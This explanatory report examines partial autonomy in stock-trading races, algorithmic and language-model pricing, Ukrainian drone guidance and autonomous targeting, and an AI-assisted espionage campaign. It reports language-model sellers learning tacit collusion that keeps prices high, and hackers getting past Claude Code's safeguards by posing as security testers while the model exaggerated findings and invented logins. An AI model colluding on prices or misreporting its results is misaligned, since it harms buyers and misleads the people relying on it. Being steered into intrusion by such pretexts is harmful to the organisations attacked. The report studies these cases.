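Most firms have used AI agents for only a year or two, but programs have done most of the trading on financial exchanges for about twenty years, and German petrol stations have used them to set prices since about 2017. These markets have the longest record of competition under partial autonomy. People write the strategy and set the limits, and the machine makes each move alone. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that many commercial pricing programs let a seller set a minimum and a maximum price. Nobody has to approve a price within those limits, so people are on the loop at best, and out of the loop when the program moves faster than they can follow.

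### Why only the fastest trader gets paid

Suppose a trading firm offers to sell shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at $100.01. The price of S&P 500 futures then jumps in Chicago, and a share in the fund is now worth $100.05. The firm's offer is out of date, or "stale", and anyone who buys at the old price gains four cents a share at the firm's expense. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer while its rivals send messages to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so only the first to arrive succeeds, even if it is just a millionth of a second ahead. If the firm is racing five equally fast rivals, it loses five times out of six. To cover such losses, firms that post offers charge all other investors slightly more.

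The firms in this race all see the same price change in Chicago, so none of them knows anything the others don't. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) tested whether competition wore away the profit, using S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index. According to the Richmond Fed's summary, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but it was just as profitable. Faster machines changed which firms got the money but not how much there was. A firm that cut its reaction time gained only until its rivals did the same, and by then they had all paid for new equipment without gaining a lasting advantage.

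*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races across a whole stock market. Ordinary trading data omit the failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel that show who lost a race, so the study used every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. A typical share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume, and six firms won 82 percent of them.

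An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races together cost investors about 0.005 percent of what they trade, or 50p on a £10,000 purchase, and about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The worldwide figure is an extrapolation, and the London data are more than ten years old. The share of trading volume that occurs in races also depends on how a race is defined, and reaches 44 percent if the slower messages can arrive up to three milliseconds late. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with an industry lobbyist's claim, quoted in the paper, that widespread racing of this kind is a myth.

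Investors are probably better off than when people did the trading, because electronic markets made buying and selling much cheaper, mostly in their early years. But trading firms now compete for microwave links, undersea cables, space next to the exchange's computers and engineers who can save a microsecond, and a tiny lead in speed decides who gets the trade. These changes happened while people were still choosing the strategies, and they persisted after every serious competitor had copied the technology.

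The races for speed result partly from the exchanges' rule of serving whoever comes first, which dates from the days of human traders, when nobody could measure a lead of five microseconds. Budish and his co-authors propose collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matching them all at a single price. A firm 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would then benefit only if the news came in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, or one time in 10,000. Otherwise the firms would all get their orders in and have to compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent.

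### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010 an American mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Staff set it to keep its sales at 9 percent of recent trading volume, with no limit on price or time. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program, following its instructions, sold faster. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest, about 9 percent, and then regained most of the sudden fall within about twenty minutes. The futures slide stopped after the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. Others have disputed how much the program contributed to the fall.

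Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, suffered a more ordinary fault. On 1 August 2012 it started using new software that its technicians had installed on only seven of eight servers. The new settings mistakenly switched on an old program that was still on the eighth server, and it sent out millions of unwanted orders. Knight's staff were watching and had the power to stop it, but they took about 45 minutes to work out what to switch off. By then the firm had lost about $460 million, and a rival took it over the following year.

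Regulators responded mainly by requiring automatic limits and pauses. Since 2011, American brokers have had to check orders against preset limits before the orders reach an exchange, and Knight was the first firm fined under that rule. Exchanges stop trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, usually 5 percent either side of its recent average. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made this circuit breaker permanent in 2019. In 2022 it did the same for another, which normally stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, as happened four times in March 2020. European Union rules in force since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once, and require exchanges to limit how many orders a firm sends for each trade it makes.

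A circuit breaker pauses trading, which gives people time to intervene. But a pause in one share makes it harder to price a fund that holds it, and on one morning in August 2015 American exchanges paused trading more than a thousand times. Circuit breakers work only because an exchange can stop every competitor at the same moment, which nobody can do to rival armed forces.

Rules on speed itself have changed much less. Aquilina and colleagues note that regulators have ruled on several proposed "speed bumps", which slightly delay incoming orders, without reaching a broad consensus. In 2016 the SEC let the exchange IEX keep a 350-microsecond delay, but in 2020 it rejected another exchange's plan to delay only traders who accept posted offers. Large exchanges still process orders one at a time for most of the day. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that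 processing orders in batches would also make small flash crashes less likely, because more firms would be willing to post offers.

### How programs can keep prices high without an agreement

In retail markets, the main worry is that pricing programs will stop competing. Suppose two shops sell rival brands that cost them $10 a unit. Each sells 180 − 10*p* + 6*q* units a day, where *p* is its own price and *q* is the other shop's. If each sets its most profitable price given the other's, both charge $20 and earn $1,000 a day. If both charged $27.50, each would earn $1,225, which maximizes their combined profit. But if one shop charges $27.50, the other can earn about $1,500 by cutting its price to $22.25.

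Whether the price cut pays depends on how fast the rival responds. If the rival takes a day to respond and both prices then fall to $20, the shop that cut its price gains about $276 on the first day and loses $225 on each later day of the price war. If the rival's program responds within an hour, the shop gains only about $11 before the losses begin. Fast repricing can therefore make high prices easier to sustain, even though each shop acts only in its own interest.

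Emilio Calvano and three fellow economists showed in 2020 that programs can learn by trial and error to keep prices well above the competitive level. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions, records the resulting profits, and gradually favours the actions that pay best over time. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The threat of losing profits in this way holds a human cartel together, but the programs learned this pattern without exchanging threats or promises.

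The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In a 2024 study, Stephanie Assad and colleagues did not know which stations had bought pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station priced, such as more frequent adjustments. Stations that appeared to adopt the software earned higher margins, but only if they had local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only after all of them had adopted it. If the software had raised margins just by judging demand better, stations with no competitors should have gained too, and the others should have gained before their neighbours adopted it. The pattern therefore suggests weaker competition, although the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour and could not observe what the programs did.

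Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found that prices can rise even when firms don't punish each other for undercutting. In their model, one firm can change its price more often than another. The slower firm knows that the faster one will respond to whatever it charges, so undercutting wins it fewer customers and it has less reason to try. A firm can also commit to a formula that sets its price according to its rival's. The table applies both ideas to the two shops.

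| Situation | Slower shop's price | Faster shop's price | Slower shop's profit | Faster shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | $20.00 | $20.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The faster shop makes its best reply to the slower shop's price | $21.10 | $20.33 | $1,010 | $1,067 |
| The faster shop always matches the slower shop's price | $27.50 | $27.50 | $1,225 | $1,225 |

In the last row, the slower shop can't win customers by undercutting, so it picks the price a monopolist would. The matching formula works only if the faster shop sticks to it, even though that shop could earn more on any given day by charging $22.25. A manager who reviewed each price would be tempted to charge that, but a program that only follows the formula will keep matching. Partial autonomy therefore makes the commitment believable. An attempt to break up secret deals would find none.

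### Language models as sellers

Critics of Calvano's experiment doubted that it described real firms. Q-learning takes a very long time to learn, loses money while it experiments, and can be exploited by a competitor who understands it. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), prices took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle in markets where every seller used a standard program that learns from its own profits. With one price change a minute, that would be between ten weeks and 19 years. When sellers of identical products compete for all the customers, most such programs eventually settle on prices near cost, which is good for buyers.

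Language models need no such training. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds, after telling them in plain language to maximise long-run profit. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices sell more, the models charged about 1.69 on average by the end. When the instructions instead repeated that the model should protect profits, prices were higher still, sometimes above the monopoly level. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment using the second set of instructions and the much more capable GPT-5.2, and got an average price of 1.79.

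To find out why, the researchers read the plans that the models wrote for themselves between rounds. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the model set substantially higher prices than it had before. This is better evidence than the plans alone, because a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choices.

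The other main criticism is that the sellers in these experiments are too alike. Fish and colleagues reply that prices stayed above the competitive level when the two sellers had different instructions. But in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one thing at a time, using the openly available model DeepSeek-R1, and found that some differences matter a great deal.

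| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient model and one that seeks quick profits | 10% |
| One model with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

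So variety among sellers reduces high prices but doesn't always eliminate them. Using models of different sizes hardly helps, because the smaller model follows the larger one's lead. Markets with many sellers look fairly safe, but the risk is greater when there are only two or three, especially if they all buy their pricing agent from the same supplier.

How a firm sets up a model also affects its prices. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, models that saw a full list of past prices and chose a new one every round kept prices high, even for identical products. Models that saw only a summary of their own results, and chose a range of prices for the next 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what keeps prices high.

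All of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments, which leave out new entrants and customers who learn to shop around. Fish and colleagues cite research in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may differ from others in many ways. The petrol study is better evidence that the effect occurs outside the laboratory.

### Agents that buy as well as sell

If customers also use agents, sellers may find it harder to keep prices high, because an agent can compare far more offers than a person can. Early experiments show that this depends on whether the agent actually compares them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. The best models came close to the ideal result when their search showed them the right businesses,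 but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as making a better offer.

Stock exchanges have the same problem, because whoever answers first wins. Sellers in such a market would do better to invest in speed than in quality. The remedy would probably be similar, and simpler to apply. A customer's agent could wait a few seconds and then consider all the offers together.

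Better agents can also get better terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes how, in December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents interviewed the employees about what they wanted and then did all the negotiating. According to VPN Central, they closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Opus, the stronger of two models, got $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, a difference of roughly 12 percent on an average deal of about $22. People with the weaker agent did not notice they were doing worse.

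The experiment was small, and the participants all worked for the company that made the agents. If everyone used the stronger model, the advantage would disappear. But customers who can't tell they are losing have little reason to switch, so this advantage could last longer than one based on a visibly lower price. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) reviews similar research and reports large differences between models in negotiations, as well as overspending and systematic biases in what agents buy.

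### What the law forbids

American and European law forbid competitors to agree on prices, but generally let a firm watch its rivals' prices and respond in its own interest. Most court cases have therefore concerned software that competitors share, especially the program that RealPage, a Texas company, uses to recommend rents to landlords. The states suing RealPage allege that landlords gave it private data on rents, discounts and vacancies, and that it used the pooled data to advise all of them, according to Oregon Business Report's *Rent-pricing case moves forward* (2026). Property managers could reject a recommendation, so a person formally made the final decision, but the states allege that RealPage pushed managers to accept its recommendations automatically.

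RealPage settled with the US Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting liability. Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* explains that the program may now use only a landlord's own data and public information when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on competing landlords' private data, but LexBlog's *2025 antitrust round up* (2026) reports that the data must be at least a year old and unconnected to active leases. The law firm Taft thinks landlords can carry on mostly as before. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that the data limits could have some effect, since unequal access to price data reduced the markup in their experiment from 22 to 7 percent.

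On 1 October 2026, *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (Perlman, 2026) reported that a federal court had refused to dismiss the states' antitrust case. Two weeks later, another court approved settlements worth almost $360 million for renters, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The 41 landlords and property managers paying the settlements deny breaking the law. Realtid reports that the renters' case against RealPage itself continues.

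Courts have disagreed about when shared software amounts to price-fixing. Baker McKenzie's *United States state antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing* (2025) contrasts two cases against Yardi, another maker of rental software. One court allowed the claim that sharing the program could be illegal in itself, while another ruled for Yardi after considering evidence from its source code. Some states have passed new laws. New York forbids landlords to set rents with programs that analyse information from several landlords, even if that information is public, though LexBlog reports that a court suspended enforcement against RealPage while the company challenges the law. California's law, which covers every industry, forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing anyone into adopting its recommended price. Connecticut's law, in force since January 2026,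 covers rental housing.

The leading European Union case is Eturas, from 2016. Lithuanian travel agencies used a common booking system whose operator announced a 3 percent cap on discounts. The EU's highest court held that judges could presume that an agency had joined in if it knew of the message and did not object or otherwise distance itself. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines add that a firm cannot escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices. A US Justice Department official likewise said that "'the model did it' is not compliance" in a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues.

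These rules fit shared software much better than they fit the experiments with language models, in which each seller had its own agent and the agents exchanged only prices. Bichler and colleagues describe commercial systems in which an agent prepares price changes for an operator to approve. Requiring a person to approve each price would probably not help much, because an operator who checked the changes one at a time would see a shop declining to undercut its rival, which is legal and usually sensible for the shop.

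## What has partial autonomy changed in combat and cyber operations?

In Ukraine, partial autonomy has weakened one of the main defences against drones, because jamming a pilot's radio link no longer reliably stops a drone already close to its target. Guided drones also seem to hit much more often than ordinary ones, though the best-known figures come from interviews. People still choose most of the targets. The evidence about cyber operations is thinner. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers had used its model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign, but it published little that outsiders could check.

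### Why drones miss, and what the software does about it

Most small attack drones in the war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by hand over a radio link while watching live video from the drone's camera. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why the link tends to fail near the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, and hills or buildings can also block the signal. Even when the link works, it can lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

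A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour crosses such a jammed zone in 8 to 12 seconds. Those are the seconds in which the pilot most needs the picture, but they are a small part of the flight. Terminal guidance only has to replace the pilot for that short time, so a small, cheap computer can do the job. CSIS describes two Ukrainian systems, VGI-9 and a module from a company called The Fourth Law, which work in roughly this way:

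1. The pilot flies the drone to the area by hand. If jamming interrupts the link on the way, VGI-9 has a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through.
2. The pilot finds a target in the video and decides to attack it.
3. The pilot locks on. With The Fourth Law's module, flipping a switch puts a red square round the target and hands control to the software.
4. One program follows the target from frame to frame, while a neural network keeps redrawing its outline.
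5. Another program steers the drone so that it keeps flying at the target.
6. If the link still works, a pilot using VGI-9 can nudge the drone towards a weaker part of the target. Otherwise the drone finishes the attack alone.

The table compares this with an ordinary drone and with one that selects its own targets.

| Step | Ordinary FPV drone | With terminal guidance | Drone that selects its own targets |
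|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the area | Person | Person | Person |
| Flying there | Person | Person | Machine |
| Finding a target | Person | Person, sometimes prompted by software | Machine |
| Deciding to attack it | Person | Person | Machine |
| Steering the final dive | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Calling off the dive | Person, while the link lasts | Person, while the link lasts | Nobody, if there is no link |

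The third row is becoming less clear. Some modules also recognise types of target, and CSIS says their range has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, so a pilot may be approving an attack on something the software noticed first.

Locking on from further away makes a jammer much less useful. A jammer that reaches 250 metres can protect a vehicle from a drone whose pilot needs the link until impact. Against a drone that locks on from a kilometre away, the jammer has to reach a kilometre, and so cover 16 times as much ground. But the defender can also jam earlier in the flight, and terminal guidance doesn't help if the pilot loses the link before getting close enough to see a target. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russian jammers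 along the front line were breaking the link soon after launch.

Long-range drones have divided the work between operator and machine differently. CSIS describes routes of more than 1,000 waypoints, which the drone follows by comparing its camera picture with stored maps because it must cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide. An operator still flew most of the final approach by hand with one successful model, the Lyutyi. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported in June the defence ministry's account of the opposite arrangement, in which the operator flies first and onboard systems take over navigation and targeting once the drone reaches a designated area.

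### Fewer drones for each hit

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, and that crews often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are informed estimates from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of which sell the guidance modules. Nobody compared similar attacks with and without the software.

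The two claims are consistent with each other. If each drone has a 15 percent chance of hitting and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight hits is 1 − 0.85^8, or 73 percent. With nine drones it is 77 percent. One guided drone with a 75 percent chance does about as well. However, the people interviewed may have worked out one figure from the other.

Attempts at the same target are not independent, because a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the second. Suppose jammers stop every hand-flown drone at half of all targets, and each drone sent at the other half has a 30 percent chance of hitting. The average hit rate is still 15 percent, but sending eight drones at each target now hits only 47 percent of targets. Sending more would hardly help, since nearly all the remaining targets are jammed. In such cases guidance not only saves drones but also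 lets a crew hit targets that no number of hand-flown drones would reach.

A successful strike also doesn't necessarily destroy its target. CSIS's interviewees expect a guided drone to strike within a reasonable radius, so it will probably hit a tank but may miss the weak spot that would destroy it. Highly skilled pilots have much less to gain from guidance, because CSIS puts their success rate at 30 to 50 percent, compared with 10 to 15 percent for most cheap FPV missions. The Fourth Law's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, claims a smaller improvement than CSIS does. UNITED24 Media quotes him as saying that the module makes strikes two to four times as effective and adds 10 percent to the cost.

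Results in combat can be worse than in tests. RBC-Ukraine reports that all of the first ten test launches of one module hit their targets, but a pilot in a brigade that bought 100 of the modules said only about half of the brigade's first 20 strikes succeeded. With so few strikes, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 27 and 73 percent.

CSIS prices The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Steckler 2026), puts it at $300. If the module adds a tenth to the cost of a drone at the CSIS price, the drone costs $500 to $1,000 without it. The table assumes that the drone costs $500 without the module and that a crew keeps sending drones until one hits.

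| Who or what steers the final dive | Chance of a hit | Cost of each drone | Average drones per hit | Average cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot | 15% | $500 | 6.7 | $3,330 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 40% | $500 | 2.5 | $1,250 |
| Software, at CSIS's rate | 75% | $550 to $800 | 1.3 | $730 to $1,070 |
| Software, at the brigade's rate | 50% | $550 to $800 | 2 | $1,100 to $1,600 |

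For an ordinary pilot, the software at least halves the cost of a hit in every case. For a highly skilled pilot, it saves money at CSIS's rate, but at the brigade's rate a $300 module makes each hit cost more than it would if the pilot flew by hand.

Pilots' time may be worth more than the drones. If each flight takes a crew half an hour, each hit takes 3 hours 20 minutes at a 15 percent success rate and 40 minutes at 75 percent, so the same crew can hit five times as many targets in the same time, even though every flight still needs a pilot. New pilots are also easier to find. CSIS says soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes many hours of practice.

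### From trials to routine use

AI-guided drones were rare when CSIS did its research. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The journalist David Axe dates the first large-scale use of AI guidance on short-range FPV drones to 2025. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes how fixed-wing drones with a much longer range followed, and in the spring of 2026 began hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

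*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, September 2026) reports that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, but doesn't give the starting number. Part of the increase must come from the growth of drone warfare as a whole. According to *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (UA.News, 2026), the ministry verified about 105,800 strikes in January and 252,460 in August, a 2.4-fold increase. If the two counts are comparable, the share of strikes that used AI guidance roughly quadrupled. The share could have risen from 2 to 8 percent or from 10 to 42 percent, and neither would show that each guided drone had become more accurate.

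The ministry's trials, run with the government's defence technology cluster Brave1, are better evidence of what the software can do. Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, pick up a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits, and six of the seven passed. A drone that hits 75 percent of the time would pass this test 84 percent of the time, so if CSIS's figure is right, about six of the seven should pass. If every drone hit only half the time, six or more would pass in 6 percent of such trials. But the ministry doesn't mention jammers, decoys or trees, and all the companies knew what the target would be.

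The largest known use of partial autonomy in combat involves the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. It is made by Eric Schmidt's company, now called Perennial Autonomy, which also builds the Bumblebee. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance. Both claims come from one unnamed defence source. A Russian security source in the same article said that most of the drones reaching Russia fly preprogrammed routes, and that people still actively control some of those aimed at the most valuable targets. Calling a Hornet "autonomous" may therefore mean that it tracks a truck with its camera, or only that it follows a route to a fixed point.

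Ten thousand launches is few compared with the roughly 680,000 drone strikes that the ministry verified from June to August. But these drones can reach supply trucks 100 kilometres from the front, which nearly all small drones once could not. If both armies had equally good drones of this type, neither would have a lead, but both would have to protect their supplies along far more road, which would count as a change in the rules under the scarcity test. Autonomy would be only partly responsible, because wings and batteries provide the range, while the software lets a drone hit a moving truck where the radio link is slow or missing.

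Software could also help defenders by steering interceptor drones into attacking drones. A person has very little time to aim at a fast target in the air, and Azhnyuk argues that a computer can detect it sooner and turn more sharply. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, from late 2025, deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko said that a full system did not yet exist, though some devices had parts of it. Perennial Autonomy makes Merops, an AI-guided system for shooting down drones, and Steckler reports that drones from Schmidt's companies, including interceptors, have flown thousands of missions. Neither source gives an interception rate, so it is hard to tell whether guidance has helped defenders as much as attackers.

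### Cables, moving targets and swarms

An army can also beat jamming without autonomy. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin cable as it flies, so there is no radio link to jam, and the pilot can steer it or turn it away until impact. The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale, and that both had turned to cables after struggling with machine vision. Russian forces had been causing serious problems with fibre-optic drones since mid-2024. By October 2025, the institute reported, Russian developers were using some of them to relay signals for other drones, which extended the range to as much as 60 kilometres.

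Jammers near the front would therefore have lost much of their value even if nobody had invented terminal guidance. A drone on a cable still needs its own pilot, who must be as skilled as before. Terminal guidance takes over the hardest part of the flight, so beginners can fly the drone, and it works where a cable cannot reach. With a cable, however, a person can still call off an attack in the last second.

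Machine vision was weak in 2025. A Ukrainian developer who had tested it for almost two years told the institute that it worked only moderately well on front-line drones, lost moving targets, and could not recognise anything from 500 metres through an FPV camera. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then turning aside and hitting a pile of debris. The trials of September 2026 tested the same tasks he said were failing, on drones of over 10 inches, and most companies passed. His criticism now seems out of date when the target is a lone vehicle in a test, but it may still apply to soldiers on foot or camouflaged guns.

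Drone autonomy still has technical limits. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models perform about 30 percent worse on the small computers that drones can carry than in the laboratory, and that models able to reason about a scene are far too slow for combat. Software can recognise a tank but has trouble telling whether it has already been destroyed. Both armies also use inflatable and plywood decoys. Larger drones flying high can navigate by comparing the ground with satellite pictures, but small drones flying low have no comparable library of images.

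Swarming, in which drones divide targets among themselves, is less developed than terminal guidance. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian forces have flown more than a hundred missions with Swarmer's software, but that the technology has proved much harder to build than expected. Azhnyuk himself called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026. Jamming can also disrupt the messages that drones in a swarm have to exchange, a weakness that a single drone in its final dive does not have.

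Steckler concludes that every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needs at least one pilot, and often a crew. One reason is that errors can build up the longer a drone flies alone. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself could go wrong on the way and threaten civilians or its own side. The risk is much lower when a drone steers itself only for a ten-second dive at a vehicle that a pilot has just identified. Such terminal guidance has therefore made pilots more productive without removing the need for them.

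### Drones that choose what to hit

Some Russian drones appear to be exceptions to Steckler's rule. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described six drones flying as a group, their wings painted different colours so they could recognise one another. According to the Institute for the Study of War, these drones navigate by the terrain, find and classify targets, select one and attack without asking an operator. Each carries a three-kilogram warhead up to 80 kilometres, and Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in what looked like trials. The description matches a drone that Ukrainian military intelligence calls the V2U. If the description is accurate, the V2U is an autonomous weapon system in the full sense, because people choose only the area and the kinds of target.

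A later case is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation, in which Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage said that operators had sent the drone to that petrol station but left it to select a target there. Its software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and never reached a tank. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the deaths the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

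The account comes mostly from one side in the war, but there is physical evidence that Russia uses such systems. Ukrainian experts found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers and no antennas for remote control in other Russian drones. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the parts were its own. A computer alone doesn't show that a drone chose its target, since terminal guidance also needs one. The researchers also say they found unencrypted code listing the kinds of object the drone should attack, which is stronger evidence. The computer is a civilian product that costs several hundred dollars, so such weapons are not much harder to build because of its price or availability.

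Target recognition in Russia's AI drones still produces many errors, Rob Lee of the American Foreign Policy Research Institute said in December 2026, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). He said Russia was using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and larger Geran drones against Kyiv. OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ* reports that he said some of these drones are fully autonomous while others combine automatic and remote control, and that nobody should use such a system without a person involved.

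An army that doesn't much mind what it hits can let software choose targets long before the software is good at it. A brigade trying to destroy a particular truck near its own troops can't accept a high rate of false alarms, but an attacker firing at a city may. Russia's use of these drones is therefore fairly good evidence that some users will let machines choose targets, but weak evidence that machines can choose them as well as pilots do.

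Jamming may not stop such weapons from striking. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, says Kyiv has one system that disrupts satellite navigation and another that interferes with radio control. In Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete* (2026), he explains that when jamming keeps a drone from identifying its target, some versions keep searching until they run out of fuel, while others strike without precisely identifying a target. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be* (Stanovych, 2026) also reports his warning that electronic warfare can neither shoot these drones down nor redirect them, and that the missiles that work against them are all imported. Jamming may still save the intended target, but the drone can then hit a nearby block of flats. To protect the whole city, the defender has to destroy the drone, which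 requires interceptors and missiles that are scarcer than jammers.

### An espionage campaign with few human decisions

Skilled people are scarce in hacking too, although jamming is not a concern there. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. By the company's account, people chose the targets and set up the system, and the agent then did most of the work of examining networks, looking for weaknesses and sorting the data it found. The hackers stepped in at only a few points in each attack, for example to decide when to move from looking around to breaking in, and what to steal. They got past the model's safeguards partly by pretending to be security testers.

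If that is right, the people acted roughly like a pilot using terminal guidance. They chose the target and approved the attack, while the machine did the skilled work in between. This could save a lot of human time. Suppose, hypothetically, that each target needs five human decisions of ten minutes each. One person could then make all the decisions for thirty targets in 25 hours, so a small group could attack many more organisations at once.

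Security researchers had doubts about the report. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that defenders normally use to confirm an attack and look for it in their own networks. The hackers relied mostly on widely available tools and failed against most of their targets. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its model is capable and that the company catches people who misuse it. Anthropic said the model sometimes exaggerated its findings or made things up, including login details that did not work. People therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time the model saved.

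The claim that AI did most of the work is also less informative than it sounds, because simple programs that scan a million internet addresses for a way in have always performed nearly all the actions in that step. It is more informative that one agent reportedly linked many different steps and needed a person only a few times for each target. That claim is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because only Anthropic and the hackers have the records needed.

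The Counteroffensive's *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, from November 2026, says that Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had each reported state-sponsored hackers exploiting their models that year. It also cites a warning from Europol, the European Union's police agency, that criminals can now prepare attacks in a few hours instead of weeks. These later reports make it more believable that AI carries out much of the work in some attacks, but they don't confirm the details of the 2025 case.

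The hackers Anthropic described used an agent that depended on a model running on the company's servers, where Anthropic could notice the activity and close their accounts. A guided drone in its final dive doesn't have this weakness. Hackers running an openly available model on their own computers would also avoid it, but might have to accept a less capable model.

The Counteroffensive argues that AI has made an old kind of war faster, cheaper and harder to detect, but has not created a new one. Still, a large enough gain in speed can change who acts first. Suppose a software company publishes a fix for a flaw, and its customers take a week to install it. An attacker who needs three weeks to work out how to exploit the flaw is too late, but one who needs three hours has most of the week to break in. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws and write fixes, but in many organisations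 a person still has to test each fix and find a time to restart the machines.

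## Does partial autonomy shift power between states or make crises harder to control?

Cheap guided drones have helped Ukraine hold off a much larger army, but it is less clear that partial autonomy favours weak states in general. So far it seems to favour states that can make machines in large numbers and reorganise their forces around them. Its effect on crises is harder to judge, because autonomous weapons have not yet played a decisive part in a crisis between major powers and most of the evidence comes from theory and wargames. Faster machines probably leave leaders less time to correct a mistake.

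### Who can copy the technology, and who can use it

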